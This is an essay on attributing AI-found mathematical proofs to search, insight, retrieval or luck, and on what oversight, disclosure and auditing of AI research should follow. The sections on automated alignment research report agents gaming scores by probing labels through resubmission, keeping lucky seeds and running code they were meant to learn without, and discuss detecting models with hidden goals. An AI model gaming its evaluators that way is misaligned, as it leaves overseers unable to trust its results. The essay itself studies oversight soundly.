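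OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model produced the proof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The announcement didn't give the number of problems in the collection. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that OpenAI's paper includes the successful prompt. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) says that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

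OpenAI also reran the problem with different amounts of computing, which few companies do. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the model succeeded about half the time at the largest token budget. That all but rules out luck on this problem. There was still selection across problems, because the company tried a list of them and announced one that worked. The same article says that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher, used a small hint to get the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture.

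Much of the mathematics in the proof already existed. Alon and colleagues trace one key step to an idea Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build the infinite towers of number fields that the proof needs, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers with stronger properties than it requires. Hendrik Lenstra had used such towers to make error-correcting codes. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, complains that the AI's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work.

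The new step was to apply these towers to points in a plane, letting the degree go to infinity. Will Sawin explains why people would have missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and take more and more points from it. Every field then gives essentially Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample with fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but that was "a very scary dynamic".

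The model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, contains evidence of both search and insight. Arul Shankar reports that the model ran quickly through a huge number of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. The chain of thought also includes a reason for trying number fields: the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, and this could be a source of counterexamples.

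Tim Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof, and t the time they would then need. Without hints, they could try every sequence of that length, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. One hint might be "look for a counterexample", which takes only one bit to encode but would surprise most experts. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence is fairly short here. If k were 15, there would be about 33,000 sequences to try, a lot for a person but not for a machine. Ma's success with a small hint fits this guess.

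**Others have built on the result.** Sawin soon gave an explicit exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, states it as 1.014114, compared with the best known upper bound of 4/3. He also simplified the construction, which had used many primes where one was enough. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. Sawin also worked out why the method probably won't extend to two neighbouring problems.

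A fair division of credit for the model's success is about 40 percent insight, 35 percent search, 20 percent retrieval and 5 percent luck. Details of the reruns would help most in refining this estimate, since OpenAI released only an abridged chain of thought for the original success. Insight would deserve more credit if the model usually turned to number fields in the successful reruns for the reason it gave, and search would deserve more if it went through dozens of areas of mathematics until one fitted.

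### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If this is never zero, the map is reversible in a small region around every point. Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant must be reversible everywhere, by another polynomial map. On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. If we write u = 1 + xy, it is

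F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(1 + 3u), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so F has no inverse. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

Alpöge published very little about how he found the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) says that his announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable 5 with work leading to the map. Alpöge didn't respond to Roytburg's request for comment for *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026). He is a professional number theorist, so his own contribution could have been anything from one sentence to the main idea.

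Nobody had published a chain of thought, so the programmer SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct one in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. SonOfLilit gave one copy of Claude the answer and asked it to write a guide without spoilers. A second copy tried to follow the guide, and SonOfLilit added or removed hints. This shows that Claude can find the map with suitable hints, but it doesn't show how Claude found the map originally.

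**Could it have come from search?** Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks brute force very unlikely. The polynomials have degree 7, so the determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant have to vanish. A map of degree 7 has only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao gives the counts as 1,299 and 120, but the argument is the same.)

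A search that used the map's simple symmetry would be much smaller than a blind search over coefficients, which looks hopeless by the count above. If we replace x, y and z with x/t, ty and t²z, the map's three outputs are multiplied by t², t and 1/t. A map of degree 7 with this symmetry has only 26 coefficients, which must satisfy at most 36 equations. A computer algebra program might be able to solve these equations, but someone would first have to think of trying this symmetry. We don't know whether Alpöge or Claude did anything like this.

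**What earlier work it used.** Nobody seems to have published a counterexample before, so Claude can't have copied the whole answer. A forum user, j2kun, passed on a claim from a shared Claude conversation that the map grew out of a similar 1999 example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, which uses fractions of polynomials. That claim is only a guess, and another user replied that we can't check it without the original conversation.

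The explanation for the counterexample came afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic, which typically has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been L, so three different pairs give the same product. But as long as L and Q have no root in common, we can recover a small change in L and Q from the change in their product. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, as a counterexample must be.

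The remaining difficulty is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one type of slice works, but says he doesn't have a fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits a geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who found it with AI one day after the announcement. This suggests an AI system could explain the map once it existed, but is weak evidence that Claude had the explanation while looking for the map. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

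Others quickly built on the map. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, according to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026). Gao then constructed new ones in higher dimensions, with Claude's help on the proofs. Van den Essen, who had written a book on the subject, described a simpler route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

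The evidence on origin is so thin that any verdict is close to a prior guess. Dividing the credit into about 45 percent search, 30 percent insight, 15 percent retrieval and 10 percent luck seems reasonable, but each figure could easily be wrong by 25 points. The missing evidence is the conversation with Claude. If Claude began with the multiplication of polynomials and derived the map from it, most of the credit should move to insight. If a program solved for the coefficients, most should move to search. If Alpöge suggested the family of maps to try, much of the insight was his.

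### The zero-free strip

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from thin regions along the edges that get narrower with height. OpenAI's October release included a proof that there are none with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ that is about 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹².

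OpenAI's figures for a typical result don't apply to this proof, because it came from outside the company's standard procedure. The number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help are unknown.

Anthropic published a more useful record of a session behind its August work on the zeros of the zeta function. One person and a coordinating copy of Claude held a single conversation over 54 hours. The coordinator sent written instructions to other copies and usually recorded its forecast of the outcome. It also required a control case, a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. An argument that works equally well for the control can't be a proof of the hypothesis. A comparable account of the strip proof would fill in the rows on attempts and cost, and provide some evidence about understanding.

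According to *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof expresses one average, built from the coefficients of the cubic theta function, in two ways. A zero too far to the right would force several quantities to be large at the same time. The proof combines this with limits on the average size of these quantities to control the error terms.

Leech and colleagues say that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for sorting whole numbers by their factors, but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote one assessment that called its originality "nothing much". The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Both assessments could be right, because a surprising theorem can come from a modest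 new idea.

Other mathematicians refined the argument within weeks. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a paper by Liu lowered the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874957, then lowers it further to 0.8748867. The gains are tiny, but the mathematicians had to work with the method itself to get them.

*A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) is weaker evidence of insight because it uses only the strip theorem's conclusion. The paper gives an upper bound on a number that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The best previous upper bound was 0.2. The strip theorem alone gives only 0.28125, but the paper combines it with other calculations to reach 0.13963.

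Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded all this work on 20 November, 45 days after OpenAI's release. If every zero lies on the centre line, there are none to the right of 7/8, and the constant is exactly zero. Mathematicians now have little reason to push the boundary lower, so if they stop using the method, that wouldn't be evidence that it lacked insight. The strip proof is still much easier to read than the full proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version of the full proof ran to over 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

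The strip proof is probably about 40 percent insight, 30 percent search, 20 percent retrieval and 10 percent luck, though this split is nearly as uncertain as the one for the Jacobian result. Fitting two methods together over 199 pages suggests some understanding of what each one requires. Luck gets a larger share than for the unit distance proof because OpenAI published no reruns of the strip proof. We also don't know what procedure produced it. If thousands of agents tried different combinations of methods, search should get most of the credit. If number theorists chose the two methods, much of the insight was theirs.

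### Do counterexamples come from search and proofs from insight?

Evaluators could save a lot of work if they could tell from the type of result how it was found. Gowers had a similar idea about the unit distance result. When he first heard about it, he thought OpenAI's model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he added that he wasn't saying this had happened.

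The shortcut works badly for the unit distance result. Erdős's conjecture is about how fast a number grows, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. The first explicit exponent in Alon and colleagues' version exceeded 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so a program that tested arrangements one by one would never have detected the improvement. Although the model's result was a disproof, it required a general argument about infinitely many arrangements.

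The Jacobian map fits the search explanation better, since a computer can check a candidate almost instantly. That makes search possible, but it doesn't show that Claude used it.

General proofs don't reliably indicate insight either. Systems in the First Proof test proved a general theorem about Möbius bands largely by retrieval, adapting Schwartz's published argument. A system can also find a proof by trying standard techniques until one works. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, so treating every other result as a product of insight would attribute 79 percent of the release to insight, however the proofs were found.

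How easy it is to check candidates is a better guide to whether search produced a result than the type of result is. Easy checking raises the prior odds of search whether the result is a counterexample or a formal proof.

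## What each origin means for overseeing AI research

An estimate that a result is 40 percent insight and 35 percent search is useful only if it changes what somebody does. It should matter most to people who oversee AI research, such as safety staff at AI companies, outside evaluators and regulators.

If a system's results come mostly from search, overseers should watch its computing budget and its checker. Suppose a system solves one kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 100 attempts a month. It will need ten months on average to solve one, or one month with ten times the computing, so anyone who knows the budget can forecast the system's progress and could also limit it. Progress should be fastest where checking is easy, as it is for software and formal proofs. The checker matters because a larger search will also find more of its flaws.

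A success that depended on luck or selective reporting is a poor guide to what the system will do next. To detect this, overseers need reruns and complete logs that include abandoned runs. Ten reruns are usually enough to separate a reliable system from a lucky one. A system that succeeds half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all ten, while one that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance. But ten reruns are too few to distinguish a 1 percent success rate from a 5 percent one.

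To judge whether a result was retrieved, overseers can check which pages the agent opened, when its training data ended, and what a specialist finds in the literature. If the decisive step was in an old paper, they should lower their estimate of the system's ability to discover things, but not automatically their estimate of the harm it could do. For example, a model that finds a forgotten recipe for a toxin is dangerous even if it understands none of the chemistry.

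A fixed list of test problems is much less reassuring when a system has genuine insight, because a new idea may let it succeed at tasks that nobody thought to list. Evaluators should write new problems after each surprising success to test how widely the idea applies. They should also expect a growing gap between the system's understanding and its supervisors'. Mathematicians can tolerate such a gap for a while, as they are doing with the Riemann proof. The gap is more worrying if the result is a new way of training AI, because a company could adopt the method without knowing when it fails.

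Overseers will rarely know how much of a result came from search, luck or insight. If they mistake search for insight, they'll run some unnecessary tests, but the opposite mistake may leave them monitoring how much computing the system uses while it already succeeds at things they never tested. When the evidence is thin, it seems wise to prepare for a system capable of insight without giving the developer credit for it.

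### What mathematicians asked for and what OpenAI released

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has made the most detailed request so far for evidence of this kind. The group grew out of OpenAI's response to a critical statement that nearly 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that its nine members are unpaid and independent of the AI companies. They can only advise, so the companies can ignore them.

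AGMAI, which received over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. The other recommendations are for companies that continue this testing anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way. If nobody fully understands it, the company should follow a longer list of norms.

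OpenAI released its results on 372 problems a week later and said that it had drawn on these recommendations. Here is how the release compares:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | "An internal frontier model", with no name |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten of the proofs |
| Summarized reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| The time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimates of computing in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours for the average result |
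| How many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| A thorough literature search, with citations | A promise of better citations in future releases |
| Readable papers in the usual mathematical style | A promise of better exposition in future releases |
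| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with protocols for revisions and citations |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for many results, with more to follow |
| Money for human understanding, which existing nonprofits would distribute | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | A statement that such testing should continue |

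OpenAI acted on most of the requests but met few of them in full. Most importantly, AGMAI wanted prompts and reasoning for every result, but for the great majority, outsiders have only the finished proof. The missing prompts must exist, and a language model could summarize the remaining reasoning, so the effort involved doesn't seem a good reason to leave them out. OpenAI may worry that detailed reasoning would help competitors.

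The number of attempts is useful, but AGMAI asked for reports of failures on problems of comparable difficulty, which would better indicate the model's chances on a particular problem.

AGMAI also wants companies to cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if the model found the idea independently. This is fair to the earlier mathematicians, but it makes citations useless as evidence of retrieval, since a cited paper may have played no part in the work. The group's technical norms also don't include reruns, which are the most direct evidence about luck because they show whether a model can find the same proof again.

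The main disagreement about work on human understanding may be over who controls it. AGMAI says companies should pay for this work but not direct it. OpenAI promised money without saying who would choose the projects. Universities also have a role, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining a machine's proof needs credit for it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October, recommends counting such work in hiring and promotion. It also advises the field to move away from valuing the first proof of a result above everything else.

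### Research without a reliable checker

Mathematicians can confirm that a proof is correct even when they disagree about whether it came from search, luck or insight. Much other research, including a lot of AI safety work, has no comparable way to confirm results.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They're most concerned about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely test this by giving the system a chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity, and must judge how strong that evidence is.

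Combining evidence from many experiments is also hard, because their errors may not be independent. Suppose 20 experiments each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 miss it is 1 in 10²⁰. But if all 20 rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all of them miss the danger when it is false, the chance is at least 5 percent. Adding more experiments that rely on the same assumption can't bring it below that. AI agents make this worse because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes.

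Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents to be harder to spot than those by human researchers. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that survive tend to be ones those judges miss. This is search exploiting its checker, which here is human approval. Agents will also make some mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model that takes it.

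In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They see two possible remedies: train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or find ways to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither remedy is proven yet.

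The argument applies most strongly to the final judgment of whether a powerful system is safe. Many smaller questions in safety research have measurable answers, and AI agents are already working on those questions.

### Did the agents' alignment methods carry over?

In April 2026 a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme reported an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents a problem that resembles supervising an AI smarter than oneself. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

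PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the ideal student 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

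The agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, so the setup was ideal for search. They also searched for flaws. One trick was to change a single prediction, resubmit, and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. On a programming task, where they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels, they ran the code to find out whether it worked. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

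Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that when the methods were tried on other tasks, the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse on code. Their explanation identifies a condition that matters, as an insight should, but they offered it after the failure instead of predicting the failure.

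A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems, improved the result by only half a point, which could have been noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the method in this trial had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the 0.97 method was apparently never tested at that scale. Anthropic's summary, however, describes the method in the trial as the agents' most effective.

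A second study, from August, had better results on transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without making the model less capable, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden.

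The top method for every fault beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of those methods did better in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The conversations are the less biased test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to try in them. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The variety of benchmarks may therefore explain much of the difference from the April study, though the models and tasks also differed.

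The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This comparison is weaker because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also acknowledge that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

The researchers took some of the precautions that overseers need elsewhere. Each agent had to write up its method before training began, and nobody could edit the write-up afterwards. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper, reports that they checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the fault it was meant to fix.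 The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet's best solution closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet's result is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but the score covers only the ten faults it was trying to fix.

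So the agents' methods can carry over to new tests and moderately larger models, at least when the agents have to satisfy several different measurements at once. Neither study shows that agents can do the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, since both gave the agents a score to improve. Companies will still be tempted to use agents more widely because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people.

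### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies also use AI to make their models more capable, and most of the evidence about how much this helps is confidential. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, see some of it.

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Over 11 weeks they interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these estimates:

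| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and called that figure very uncertain.

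Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But it also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

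One reason to place some trust in the verdict is that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Through its access, METR also saw information that the public couldn't. In August Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version of that report added that the company had plausibly already exceeded that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). From figures in the confidential version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with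 Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The assessment doesn't settle whether Anthropic's AI contributes search or insight. Its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where search works well, and a system that only ran experiments faster could produce the same speed-up. We'd expect insight to speed up work on vaguer research problems too, but METR's main estimate doesn't cover those. The distinction matters for safety research because if AI mainly speeds up work that is easy to check, models could become more capable faster than people learn to judge whether they're safe.

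### The case for withholding details and the case against

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Deep access for evaluators is meant to substitute for full publication. Commercial secrecy may also serve safety, because if AI is advancing dangerously fast, publishing the methods that speed it up would make things worse. This argument deserves weight, but it also favours Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies.

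The British House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He recognized the case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that a committee can read it in confidence and asked for a copy by 11 December.

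His point is good, because a confidential copy wouldn't inform competitors unless somebody leaked it. But a committee of politicians may not be able to judge technical evidence that left both METR and Anthropic's own researchers uncertain. A second team of specialists could judge it, and Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. If Anthropic gave one of them METR's evidence but not METR's conclusions, the public could learn, without seeing the evidence, whether the two teams reached the same estimate.

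Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more general objection. Auditors in other fields use settled methods to check standardized claims, but none exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Researchers have to develop these methods by criticizing one another's evidence, which they can't do if it stays secret. A second confidential team would answer Byrne's concern better than Cotra's, because it would test one estimate but wouldn't help the wider field improve its methods.

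The case for secrecy also depends on what is being withheld. Disclosing a new training technique could clearly help a competitor, but disclosing how many problems a model failed to solve, or how many attempts a proof took, would reveal much less about how to build the model. Those numbers are also among the most useful facts for working out where a result came from, so companies should need a specific reason to withhold them.

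### Who should pay for reruns and audits?

Only the developer can rerun an unreleased model, and reruns are fairly cheap. At the estimated $100 to $1,000 per result, OpenAI could rerun a random sample of 40 of its October results ten times each for $40,000 to $400,000. This would be enough to estimate the average rerun success rate to within about 16 percentage points. The same sum would be a serious expense for a mathematics department. It seems fair for the company to pay, since it chose to announce the results and benefits from the publicity. An outsider should pick the sample so that the company can't choose its most reliable successes.

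AGMAI applies similar reasoning to literature searches and readable write-ups, which it says companies should do themselves instead of leaving them to mathematicians. These tasks mostly take skilled people's time, and if companies don't provide it, unpaid referees and junior researchers probably will.

Audits are harder to fund because an auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to please it. Anthropic says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly for data analysis. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 1,100 hours, which would cost around $165,000 at $150 an hour. That is a small sum for a large AI company but a burden for a nonprofit that has to repeat the work for every company and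 every new generation of models.

Companies could reasonably pay into a common fund while a body they don't control chooses the auditors. AGMAI's plan for funding human understanding already separates payment from control in this way. But a fund can't give auditors access. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and decided what METR could publish, so even a well-funded auditor will need either the company's continued goodwill or a law requiring it to open its records.
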